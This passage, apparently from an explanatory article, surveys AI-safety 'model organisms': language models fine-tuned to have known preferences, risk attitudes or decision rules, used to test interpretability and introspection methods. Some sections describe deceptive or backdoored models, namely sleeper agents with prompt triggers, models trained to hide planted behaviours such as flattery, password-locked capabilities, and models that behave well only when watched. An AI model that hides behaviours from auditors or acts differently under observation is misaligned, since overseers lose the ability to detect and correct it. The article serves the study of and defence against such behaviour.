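# Model organisms of fine-tuned behaviour: building language models with a known property

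## What these models are and why researchers build them

In AI safety research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a particular property. The property might be a preference for small flats over large ones, a rule for answering yes or no, a false belief, a habit of flattery, or a tendency to recommend lower doses for one group of patients. Some of these would be worrying in a real product, and others are of no interest in themselves. In both cases, the researchers know something about the model that nobody knows about an ordinary one, and they can use that knowledge to check a method or a hypothesis.

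### The missing answer key

Developers decide how a language model learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Suppose somebody develops a technique for identifying a model's preferences, applies it to a commercial chatbot, and reports that the chatbot favours one political party. Nobody can confirm or refute that result, because the developer never specified the chatbot's preferences and the chatbot's own account of its politics would also need checking.

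A partial remedy is to test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, borrowed their tests from economists who survey people about goods that have no market price. They gave six models a published survey on water quality and asked each to advise a household on whether to vote for a clean-up at a given yearly tax. Claude Haiku 4.5 advised voting yes in all 600 trials of the first round, even when the tax was $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000, so its answers can't be used to estimate what the clean-up is worth. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of economic coherence that the study could score, but at the $75,000 income their advice implied values about four and six times the human averages. The tests cannot show whether those values are wrong, because an answer can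 be coherent without being correct.

Beliefs raise the same difficulty. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had some condition and then, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the reported probability reflected all the information the model had, the decision should give an observer no further evidence of whether the patient had the condition. The decisions did give further evidence, though only a little for the strongest models, so the reports were incomplete. Passing this test would have been less informative than failing it, because an agent that acts at random and reports random numbers also passes. The paper therefore adds a second test, which requires actions to shift systematically as the reported probability rises. Even passing both tests shows only that a model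 behaves as if it holds the belief.

Planting a property gives these tests a known correct answer. If researchers have trained a model to approve car purchases based on colour and horsepower, a technique that identifies brand as the basis is wrong. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this kind of known answer "exact ground truth" in *Pando*, a collection of models with planted decision rules.

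### How a language model learns, and how to look at one

A language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To write, it draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. What it computes depends on its parameters, which in current models number in the billions. Training adjusts them to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did. The usual choice, as *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, is the negative log-likelihood of the training text:

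loss = − Σ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the actual token at position t. The loss for that token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

Developers first train a model with this loss on an enormous body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns that model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly use post-training to make models more capable. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, and researchers also make model organisms by fine-tuning. They usually start with a model that has already been through post-training, although many papers call it the "base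 model".

Two kinds of fine-tuning recur in this work. Supervised fine-tuning uses the loss above on example responses. The prompt x goes in as context, and typically only the tokens of the response count towards the sum, so the model learns to give the answer and not to write the question. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs instead: for each prompt, a preferred response a and a rejected response b. Write p for the model in training and p₀ for the starting model, and the loss on one pair is

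loss = − log σ( β [ log p(a|x)/p₀(a|x) − log p(b|x)/p₀(b|x) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training p equals p₀, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the model comes to favour a over b more than the starting model did. The constant β governs how far the model has to move: with a large β, a small shift is enough to satisfy the loss.

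Training with either loss can update all the parameters, but most builders of model organisms use LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA keeps each original parameter matrix W fixed and learns a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16.8 million numbers, but a rank-8 correction to it needs only 65,536. Zhong and colleagues used rank 8 for their decision rules. Removing the correction, called an adapter, restores the starting model exactly, which makes the two models easy to compare.

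A model's parameters stay fixed while it is in use, but its activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token, change with the text. Black-box methods use only the model's inputs and outputs, sometimes including token probabilities. White-box methods also involve reading the activations, or altering them and observing what changes. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, compare the black-box researcher to a psychologist running behavioural experiments and the white-box researcher to a neuroscientist recording from single neurons. They add a third approach, which is to ask the model, as people mostly do with one another.

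### Specify, generate, train, check, use

Building and using a model organism takes five steps, which the work of Zhong and colleagues shows clearly. First, they wrote a specification, a statement of the target property exact enough for a computer to apply. They used a randomly drawn decision rule over ten named facts about, for example, a car. Other researchers specify a property with a list of numbers, or with a scoring function that rates how much of the property a text shows. Second, they generated training data with a program that made up cars, applied the rule to each, and wrote out each description with its yes-or-no answer. Third, they fine-tuned a small chat model on these examples. Fourth, they checked the result and kept only models that agreed with the rule on more than 95% of validation examples. Fifth, they showed an AI agent ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output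 of a white-box tool, and had it predict the model's other decisions.

Training puts the rule into the model's parameters. Writing it into the prompt would have been much less work, but a tool could then succeed by reading the prompt, and the experiment would not test whether the tool can find what a model has learned.

Researchers need to check what a model has learned because fine-tuning rarely installs a specification perfectly. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for imaginary characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character weighed five attributes, with the weights drawn at random. Before asking the models to describe these preferences, the team used new choices to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute. It then graded the models' descriptions against these learned weights rather than the target weights. Without that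 step, a model that had learned the wrong preference and reported it accurately would have appeared to have poor self-knowledge.

Researchers can also use the last step to rank whole families of tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and trained them further to make them less likely to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the target, and in 58.0% when it also had a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to complete. The logit lens, a white-box tool that translates intermediate activations into words, helped little on any kind of target. The team could calculate these success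 rates only because it knew which behaviour each model had.

### Where the name comes from

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026), biologists used the term "model organism" only occasionally before the 1990s, when the genome projects spread it. The practice is older. In 1906 the Wistar Institute standardised its laboratory rats so that results would vary less between animals. In 2000 the US National Institutes of Health made the category official by listing the mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, frog, roundworm, social amoeba and budding yeast, and a year later it added thale cress, a small weed. Biologists study these species to learn about others too, including humans, though philosophers disagree about what justifies inferences from one species to another.

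Biologists use such animals in two ways. They may study the mouse as it is, because it shares ancestry and much of its development with other mammals, or they may breed a mouse to fall ill. Strains prone to mammary tumours go back to the 1910s and 1920s, and laboratories now keep mice with counterparts of Alzheimer's disease and lupus. Researchers using a disease model also have to consider whether the mouse has the human disease or only similar symptoms. A language model with a planted property is much closer to the mouse bred to be ill. The nearest equivalent to the plain laboratory mouse would be an ordinarily trained model that many groups study, such as Google's Gemma.

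*Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues, 2023), a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, brought the term into AI safety as the name of a research programme. It addressed models that perform well in training but pursue some other aim once in use, or wherever people watch less closely. Nobody had strong evidence of such failures, and a model that deceived its developers well would also evade detection in their tests. The proposal was therefore that researchers deliberately build deceptive models, study what causes the failure, and test remedies on them. It also had a political purpose, which was to produce undeniable examples that would help laboratories and governments agree on costly precautions.

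They acknowledged that such examples differ in what they prove, and ranked them by realism. At the bottom, a model misbehaves after researchers have explicitly trained or prompted it to, which shows only that the behaviour is possible. At the next level, the behaviour appears in a setting that favours it, and above that, under normal training. At the top, it appears even though the developers trained against it, which would be evidence of how likely the failure is in practice. How much unrealistic steering a demonstration needs roughly indicates how far off the problem is. One commenter on the proposal thought this too generous and held that experiments with any such "spoonfeeding" are not very informative. Another wondered whether "demonstrations of misalignment" would have been a plainer name. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an early product of the programme, Hubinger and colleagues trained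 models to misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt.

The term "model organism" no longer refers only to misaligned models. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) defines it as any language model that researchers have deliberately fine-tuned to show a specific behaviour.

### Three types, and a dispute about the word

The term "model organism" covers many kinds of model, which *Three types of model organism* (Ward, 2026) sorts by purpose. Researchers build worst-case organisms to make a problem as hard as they can. Ward's examples include sleeper agents, the AuditBench models, and password-locked models, which show an ability only to a user who supplies the password. A safety technique's success on such an organism is meant to show that it should also work on the real case, which is expected to be easier.

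To build a natural organism, researchers start with a realistic training process, change something a developer might plausibly change, and observe what follows. Ward's leading example is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Natural organisms are meant to show that ordinary development could produce the failure.

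To build a constructed organism, researchers give a model the property directly, using any method that works, including methods no developer would use. They may train the model on an explicit specification for scheming, or on false facts so that it acts on beliefs they chose. They hope to learn from these models how a real system with that property would behave. Ward would like several such models, built by independent methods, because a tendency found in all of them would be more likely to appear in the real system.

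Commenters under the post doubted that the categories are distinct. One asked what separates worst-case from constructed organisms, since both come from optimising directly for the property. Others replied that a worst-case organism has to be difficult and a constructed one has to be realistic, and that neither needs the other quality. Another commenter thought both types served to test auditing and control techniques, and would have kept a separate category for models that show how easily someone could instil a behaviour such as a secret loyalty. Another objected to Ward's statement that researchers "hope" the worst case is harder than reality, arguing that a model organism can show that a failure exists but never that it does not. Ward answered that the method requires good reasons for believing the organism is harder, not just hope.

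One commenter also raised the case of models that lack something, such as a "helpful-only" model whose developers left out the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Biologists would call this a knockout, after animals in which they have disabled a gene. Ward would class it as a natural organism. The commenter also wanted to rename the constructed type "trait models"; "pathology models" is another candidate. Under the strictest version of this scheme, "model organism" would apply only to models from training processes that real companies use or might use. The term would then cover Gemma but no longer cover the sleeper agents and AuditBench models. This would be closer to the term's meaning in biology, since nobody built the fruit fly to have the property under study. But it would conflict with current usage, because Zhong and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use "model organism"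 for exactly the models that would lose the name.

Models built as answer keys don't fit comfortably into any of Ward's types. A random preference about condos, for example, is not a worst case, doesn't come from a realistic training process, and isn't a property anyone fears in a future system. Researchers use these models to test whether a technique, or the model's own report, recovers something they know is there. Applying the result to deployed models assumes that the organism is sufficiently like them, as Wang and colleagues note. Zhong and colleagues rely on a weaker assumption. Their planted rules are simpler than anything an auditor would face in practice, and they argue that a tool that struggles with these rules is unlikely to manage the harder problem. This reverses the worst-case argument, in which success on a hard case is supposed to carry over to easier ones.

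## Specifying a property with sampled numbers

One of the simplest ways to specify a property exactly is with a list of random numbers. The researchers know the numbers, nobody could have guessed them beforehand, and standard statistics can estimate how much of the list a model has learned. Plunkett and colleagues specified consumer preferences this way, with five numbers for each of a hundred imaginary shoppers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) used one number, which they chose rather than drew at random, to set how strongly a model avoids financial risk.

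### A hundred shoppers

Each of the hundred characters makes one kind of choice. Macbeth chooses between condos, Thor between refrigerators, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the characters, the kinds of choice and five numerical attributes for each kind, with a little human editing. The attributes of a vacuum system, for example, are suction power, noise level, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration efficiency.

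Plunkett and colleagues drew five weights for each character, one per attribute, uniformly from −100 to +100. A positive weight means the character wants more of that attribute, a negative weight means he wants less, and a weight near zero means he hardly cares. These 500 numbers are the whole specification. To score an option, a program rescales each attribute so that its lowest possible value is 0 and its highest is 1, multiplies it by its weight, and adds the five products. The character chooses the option with the larger sum.

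For example, a character with the weights (80, −40, 10, −70, 25) might have to choose between option a, with rescaled attributes (0.9, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4), and option b, with (0.4, 0.8, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7).

a: 72 − 8 + 5 − 42 + 10 = 37

b: 32 − 32 + 9 − 7 + 17.5 = 19.5

He chooses a. Option a is 40 points better on the first attribute and 24 points better on the second, while b is 35 points better on the fourth and slightly better on the third and fifth. The training example contains the character's name, the raw attribute values and the chosen option. It omits the weights and the margin of 17.5, so a narrow win looks the same in training as a large one. The team generated 50 choices for each of the hundred characters and fine-tuned both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on all 5,000, so each model learned all hundred preferences together.

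The random draw matters because language models can already predict many human preferences. If Macbeth had sensible tastes, such as high ceilings and plenty of light, a model without the fine-tuning could make most of his choices correctly and describe his preferences. With random weights, he is as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so a model that reports his preference for low ceilings must have learned it from the fine-tuning.

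### Recovering the weights from choices

To estimate the learned weights, the team had each trained model make 50 new choices for every character, each in a separate conversation and with the randomness of sampling switched off. The team then fitted a logistic regression to each character's choices, which has the form

log [ P(a) / P(b) ] = v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + v₃d₃ + v₄d₄ + v₅d₅

where dᵢ is the difference between the options on attribute i. For the pair above, the differences are (0.5, −0.6, −0.4, 0.5, −0.3). The regression finds the coefficients v that best account for the options the model actually chose. These coefficients are the learned weights, as opposed to the target weights in the specification.

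A model's choices reveal the ratios between its five weights but not their overall size, because doubling every weight doubles both sums and leaves each choice unchanged. If a model always followed its weights, an unregularised regression would also never settle on coefficients, because larger ones would always fit the choices better. Plunkett and colleagues prevented this with a prior that pulls the coefficients towards zero. They compared sets of weights by their correlation, r, which ignores overall size.

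The attributes also have to vary independently. If larger condos always cost more, regression could not separate a preference for space from a preference for higher prices. The method also assumes that the model chooses by a weighted sum of the attributes. If a model instead rejected every vacuum cleaner louder than 65 decibels, the regression would still fit five weights, but they would describe the model's choices badly.

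The target and learned weights correlated at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. The correlations presumably fell short of 1 partly because of estimation error, since 50 choices are not many for estimating five coefficients. The team suspected that the models had also kept some of their common-sense preferences.

### Asking the model for its weights

A third set of numbers came from the models themselves. The team showed each trained model a character and a pair of options, as before, but told it not to give the decision and instead asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. They averaged the answers to ten such questions per character to get the model's reported weights. Each question was asked in a new conversation, so the model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices.

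| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Target and learned weights | .84 | .87 |
| Learned and reported weights | .54 | .50 |
| Learned weights and the starting model's reports | .10 | −.01 |
| Learned and reported, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Native preferences, learned and reported, before that training | .46 | .40 |
| Native preferences, learned and reported, after it | .71 | .70 |

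A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for only a little under a third of the variation in the learned weights. But the starting models, which had never seen the characters' choices, did no better than about .10 on the same questions, so the trained models were not merely guessing what a person in Macbeth's position would want. GPT-4o's .10 is slightly above zero, as expected if the trained model had kept a little of its original preferences.

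In a second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned the models again on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested them on the other 50. They then swapped the halves and averaged the results. The correlations rose to .74 and .75, close to .80, the highest they knew of for people describing their own choices. They used the target weights as the correct answers rather than the learned ones, which taught the models some slightly wrong answers about themselves. But if the learned weights had drifted from the targets towards common sense, a model could have matched them better simply by shifting its reports in the same direction, and using the target weights ruled this out.

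*Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends this kind of training from many characters in one model to many models. It trains a single LoRA adapter on a collection of models with known behaviours, so that each model describes its own behaviour when the adapter is attached. It then tests the adapter on models held out of training.

In the third experiment, training on accurate reports about the original characters also improved the models' reports about preferences that the team had not planted. The team had the models choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and estimated the weights from those choices. The training raised the correlation between these weights and the ones the models reported from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

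Without a random draw, however, a model may use common sense both to choose Valjean's cereal and to describe his preferences, and the two will agree even if the model has no knowledge of how the choice came about. This would explain why the correlations were already .46 and .40 before the extra training. The gain is harder to explain this way, though some of it may come from practice with the answer format, such as when to use negative numbers.

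### Setting a risk attitude in advance

Buchanan and Foster measured how twelve language models trade return against risk, and then trained one of them to make the trade at a rate they had chosen. Their prompt offers two investment portfolios, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ in per cent, and ends with the words "I choose Option", so that the model's next token is its choice. They assume that a portfolio's utility is

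V = μ − βR, where R = σ² + μ²

R is the average of the squared return (its raw second moment). A positive β makes the chooser risk averse, a negative β makes it risk seeking, and when β is zero, only the expected return matters.

The paper's sample question offers a choice between a portfolio with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and one with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20%. R is 125 for the safer portfolio and 544 for the riskier one, so the two tie when 5 − 125β = 12 − 544β, or β = 7/419 ≈ 0.0167. Anyone with a higher β would choose the safer portfolio. All twelve models were risk averse, but their β values were between 0.0031 and 0.0114, so by this formula they would all favour the riskier portfolio. Measuring β requires pairs of portfolios that tie at many different values of β.

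The formula connects to a language model through its logits, the raw scores it gives to tokens before turning them into probabilities. The probability of a token is proportional to exp(u/τ), where u is its logit and τ is the temperature, a setting that makes sampling more or less random. Buchanan and Foster assume that the logit of an answer label is κV plus a constant shared by both labels. At temperature 1, the constant cancels and

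log [ P(A) / P(B) ] = u_A − u_B = κ(V_A − V_B) = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

Economists have long used the same equation, called conditional logit, to model people's choices. They have to infer people's utilities from those choices, but researchers can read the logit gap directly from a single run of a model with public weights.

The scale κ is the number of logit units per unit of utility, and researchers can't separate it from the strength of the preference with a single pair of portfolios. A gap of 3.5 in favour of the riskier portfolio on the sample question fits both a risk-neutral model with κ = 0.5 and a model with κ = 1 and β = 0.0084. Pairs with different trade-offs identify β, because a regression of the gaps on Δμ and ΔR has slopes κ and −κβ, and dividing the second by the first gives −β. If researchers see only sampled choices and don't know the temperature τ, they still can't identify κ, because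 doubling κ and τ together leaves every probability unchanged. For much the same reason, choices don't determine the size of Macbeth's weights.

Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They used two targets, β = 0.0001, which is nearly risk neutral, and β = 0.0045. The portfolios (5%, 10%) and (8%, 40%) tie at a β of about 0.0019, so a model at the lower target should choose the second and a model at the higher target should choose the first. The main part of the loss is the distance between the model's logit gap and the gap given by the formula, averaged over the training pairs. Every example therefore includes a number for how strong the preference should be, whereas Macbeth's examples show only which condo he took. Further terms penalise the model for favouring an answer because of its label or position, for putting probability on tokens other than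 the labels, and for changing its odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one is added.

β does not depend on κ, so they could choose κ for convenience. For the lower target, they tried κ values of 1, 2 and 4, and kept 1. At 4, adding a clearly worse portfolio changed the odds between the other two much more than at 1.

They tested the trained models on new pairs, each presented twice with the labels swapped to cancel any position bias.

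| Model | Target β | Estimated β | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 0.0091 | 0.0004 |
| Nearly risk neutral | 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| More risk averse | 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

Both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster write that they lie within them. The estimates miss by about 4.3 and 3.5 of Buchanan and Foster's own standard errors, and a 95% interval extends to only about two. The misses are small. On the (5%, 10%) and (8%, 40%) pair, they shift utility differences of about 2.8 and 3.9 by 0.02 and 0.09.

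A more serious worry is that the estimate depends on how the question is worded. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same choices to the starting model as a compact list, its estimated β fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, almost to the lower target, with no training. A third wording gave 0.0058, and letting the model reason before answering gave 0.0050. They tried these variations only on models they had not trained, so the close match to the targets has been shown only for one prompt and single-token answers. It is unclear whether the training installed a general attitude to risk or one specific to that prompt.

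### Models that describe a trained attitude

Buchanan and Foster measured the trained models' choices but did not ask the models about their attitude to risk. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), which Plunkett and colleagues built on, Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned other models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour and then asked them about it. The models described their new tendency with significant accuracy, although the training examples never stated it and nothing in the conversation hinted at it.

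Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the risk experiment on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. They trained it to choose gambles, such as an even chance of a large reward, over smaller certain rewards. They then asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, how it had been fine-tuned, and where it fell on a scale from 0 (completely risk averse) to 100 (completely risk seeking). Every response in their test counted as self-aware. The result was the same with the smallest possible LoRA adapter, a rank-1 correction to one matrix in one layer.

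*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that in many experiments of this sort the adapter essentially adds one fixed vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards a general concept whatever the prompt. When Bozoukov and colleagues took such a vector from their risk model and applied it on its own, the answers again all counted as self-aware. A constant push towards risk may explain this, since it would make a model both take gambles and answer "risk" when asked about itself, without using information about its own behaviour.

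It is hard to see how one fixed push towards a concept could make a model correctly describe the preferences of a hundred shoppers, which depend on 500 unrelated weights. The model has to describe Macbeth as wanting low ceilings, for example, and Thor as wanting a noisy refrigerator. This is the main advantage of sampled numbers over a broad trait, for which an answer of "risk" or "safety" is right half the time by luck and could be produced by many processes.

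### Whose preference is it?

In the shopping experiments, the model's job, according to its prompts, is to make "hypothetical decisions on behalf of different people or characters". One may therefore object that the model has no preference about condos and has only learned something about Macbeth, as it might have from the play. Its report would then describe a character rather than itself.

Using random weights doesn't answer this objection, because a model can learn random facts about a character as well as sensible ones. The third experiment doesn't answer it either, because its "native" preferences belong to characters such as Jean Valjean. The design also can't show what the weights attach to. Each character makes only one kind of choice, so the weights behind Macbeth's choices of condo might be tied to Macbeth, to condos, or only to the combination of the two.

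The objection matters little if the model organism is used to test a tool that tries to recover decision weights. Some process in the model turns attributes into choices for Macbeth. The team knows the weights it aimed for and has measured the ones the model uses, so the team can check whether the tool finds them. The same would be true of a planted decision tree. But if the experiment is meant to show that models know themselves, it must distinguish "I weigh price heavily" from "Macbeth weighs price heavily".

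The evidence from trained risk attitudes is better on this point. Gemma-2-9B answered questions about "you" rather than a character, and Buchanan and Foster asked their models which portfolio "you prefer". But the properties trained in those experiments are much coarser. A direct test would combine the two designs by training random weights without naming any character, then comparing the model's reports about itself with its reports about a character who has other weights.

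### Accurate reports without introspection

Even a report about the model itself may not come from introspection. Plunkett and colleagues took no position on whether their models introspect. Fine-tuning on choices might have disposed the models to state the right weights as a side effect.

Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, call this possibility causal bypassing. The experimenter intends training to change an internal state, which should then produce the report. In causal bypassing, training changes the state and the report separately, so the report is accurate but does not depend on the state. Betley and colleagues had raised the same doubt about their risk-seeking models, whose behaviour and descriptions could be "two different effects of the same training data". Morris and Plunkett think the distinction matters for safety because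 stored self-knowledge is likely to fail in situations that training never covered, whereas a report that depends on the current state might still be right.

*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) shows how easily such a side effect can arise. Its experiment trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer 500 questions with arbitrary words. When asked what its first word would be in reply to one of these questions, the model tended to name the right word, though it had never trained on questions about itself. The paper's explanation is that the model had simply linked the word to the question, and the link still worked when the question appeared inside a question about the model. In the shopping experiment, the questions about the weights also repeat the character and the options, so such links could carry over. They would not be enough by themselves, because a model that has seen only choices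 has to turn those choices into five numbers.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in their outside review *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the shopping experiment "the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature". They agree that a model cannot work out the weights from the prompt or from common sense. But they point out that anyone who can sample the model's choices can estimate the weights too, as the researchers did, so the model has an advantage over an outsider only if the outsider is limited to a single conversation. They also want evidence that the model represents its own decision process. Its reports don't provide this, because a stored fact about its preferences would produce the same reports.

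The second experiment is especially open to this doubt because it trained the reports directly. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models that learned, from correct answers alone, to report a signal in their own activations. Their reports tracked the signal well when it varied naturally, but mostly failed to follow it when the experimenters altered it directly. Likewise, the training behind the rise to .74 and .75 may have made the reports more accurate without tying them any more closely to the process that makes the choices. The parallel is only suggestive, because the signals in that study were momentary activations, not lasting preferences.

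### Repeating the experiment on open models

OpenAI does not publish the weights of GPT-4o, so nobody outside the company could examine the internals of the first shopper models. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models, with 100 characters and no training on reports. Token probabilities also gave a better estimate of the learned preference weights, because a choice made with 98% probability indicates a stronger preference than one made with 52%.

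Qwen3 models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose according to the target weights, with correlations of about .9 between target and learned weights. When the team trained all the layers, only the largest model learned to report its new preferences with any accuracy. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices, which the team could not fully explain. Results were similar for Google's Gemma-4, where some versions with 31 billion parameters both chose and reported well, but no run of the smaller model did. The original finding therefore holds beyond GPT-4o, but depends on the model and details of the training.

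In a tuned version of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, the reports also became accurate later than the choices did. After 1,000 training steps, target and learned weights correlated at .82, but learned and reported weights correlated at only .25. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were .92 and .83. So learning to make the choices did not automatically teach the model to describe them. But Gemma-4 showed no such delay, and Qwen3's reports were fairly good even early on when it could reason before answering.

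Atkinson and colleagues suspected that where the network stored a preference determined how accurately the model reported it. When they removed parts of the adapter layer by layer, they found that the newer, more accurate version of Qwen3 stored its preferences five or six layers earlier. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had reported badly. Its reports improved markedly, but training only later layers had no such effect. The parts of the network that put things into words may be able to use a preference only if it is stored early, though a preference stored late can still affect the choice between A and B.

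To test whether the choices and the reports had a shared cause, the team made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the same new character and chose well for him, but only one reported his weights accurately. For each model, the team estimated how much every part of the newly trained adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports, then compared the two patterns. The average similarity was .34 in the accurate models and .08 in the others. Switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task also restored more of the other task in the accurate models than in the others.

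This is evidence against a complete bypass, at least for Qwen3, since the choice and the report depend on much the same trained parameters. The evidence applies to groups of models and not to single models, because the two groups' similarity scores overlap. The role-play objection also remains. If the model had stored the plain fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, and used it both to choose his condo and to describe his taste, the choice and the report would share a cause in the same way.

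## Specifying a property with a sampled rule

With preference weights, every attribute shifts a choice slightly in one direction. Under a rule, most of the input has no effect, and the rest matters only in certain combinations. For example, a buyer following a rule might ignore the price and accept a black front-wheel-drive car only if it has no more than 350 horsepower. Training a model to follow a rule therefore lets an auditor ask more specifically which facts the model's decision depends on, and how.

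### Rules written by hand

Early designs used rules that researchers wrote themselves. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to follow a wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. They wrote twelve such rules, one for each set of questions. Depending on the rule, a model given Bob's name accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, places a city in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, or calls a city a capital if it is the largest in its region. They trained eight starting models on each of the twelve rules, producing 96 model organisms.

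The team tested whether the activations still carried the correct answer when the model gave Bob's answer. It trained probes (simple linear classifiers) on the activations from Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. The score was the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. The best type of probe averaged 0.79, compared with 0.53 for a probe fitted to Bob's answers and 0.87 for one fitted to the correct answers in Alice's prompts. It therefore recovered about three quarters of the difference between those two reference scores. The models did not learn every rule equally well. On the capitals questions, the reference scores were 0.89 and 0.93, which left almost nothing to recover.

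In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can state a rule that its training data only illustrates. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions, each given a random six-letter name. The data contained no definitions, but the model could write correct ones for most of the simple functions, such as x + 14. It struggled with functions that both multiply and add. A model might sometimes answer "x + 14" regardless of its training, so the team compared its answers for each name with its answers for the other names.

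In another of their tasks, each training example was a single flip of a biased coin. Telling a coin with a 70% chance of heads from one with an 80% chance, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips, so the model had to combine evidence from many examples. Its stated probabilities were not very accurate, but models trained on the 80% coin gave more weight to the answer 0.8 than those trained on the 70% coin. This difference alone was enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. Results were weaker when the training data mixed two functions without naming either, and models identified the pair more often than chance but still not often.

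These results complicate any test of white-box tools. If a model can state its rule after training only on answers, an auditor with such a tool may have done no better than one who asked the model what its rule was.

### Drawing a decision tree at random

Zhong and colleagues published Pando in April 2026. It uses randomly drawn decision trees instead of handwritten rules, and varies what the models say about their decisions. Its three scenarios are deciding whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each scenario has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five with whole numbers. For a car, the two-valued fields are make (Toyota or BMW), colour (black or white), drive (front-wheel or all-wheel), interior (leather or cloth) and condition (new or used). The whole-number fields are year, horsepower, fuel economy, number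 of seats and price, each drawn uniformly from a range, such as 100 to 600 for horsepower.

A program draws each rule as a tree of depth d, where d is between 1 and 4. It picks d of the ten fields and builds the tree so that every path from the top to a final yes or no tests each of those fields once. It splits numeric fields near the middle of their range. It draws the final answers at random but keeps the share of yes between 40% and 60%, so that always guessing yes doesn't predict a model well.

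Suppose the program draws a tree of depth 3 and picks drivetrain, colour and horsepower. The tree might test the drivetrain first, then the colour, and then whether the car has more than 350 horsepower, with these results:

| Drivetrain | Colour | Up to 350 hp | Over 350 hp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-wheel | White | yes | yes |
| Front-wheel | Black | yes | no |
| All-wheel | White | no | no |
| All-wheel | Black | no | yes |

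A black all-wheel-drive car with 400 horsepower gets a yes, and the same car in white gets a no. The brand, age and price don't affect the answer. Real Pando trees can be more irregular than this one, because each branch may test the fields in its own order and use its own threshold.

For each tree, the team generated 100,000 examples with answers and trained Gemma-2-2B, a small chat model from Google, on them for one pass. They worded the examples using about 1,000 sentence patterns and about 600 ways of asking for the decision, so that the model could not tie the rule to one phrasing. The tests use a fixed wording that appears in none of those patterns. About nine in ten models reached the required 95% accuracy in this new wording, and the team retrained the others from a different random seed. The final set has 20 models for each combination of depth, scenario and type of explanation,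 or 720 in total. The few remaining errors do not affect the results, because the 100 test inputs for each model include only those it decides according to its rule.

### Why ten answers leave the rule open

The agent that predicts a model's decisions from ten examples consists of two language models. GPT-5.1 writes a rule in words, and GPT-4.1 applies it to each of the other ninety inputs.

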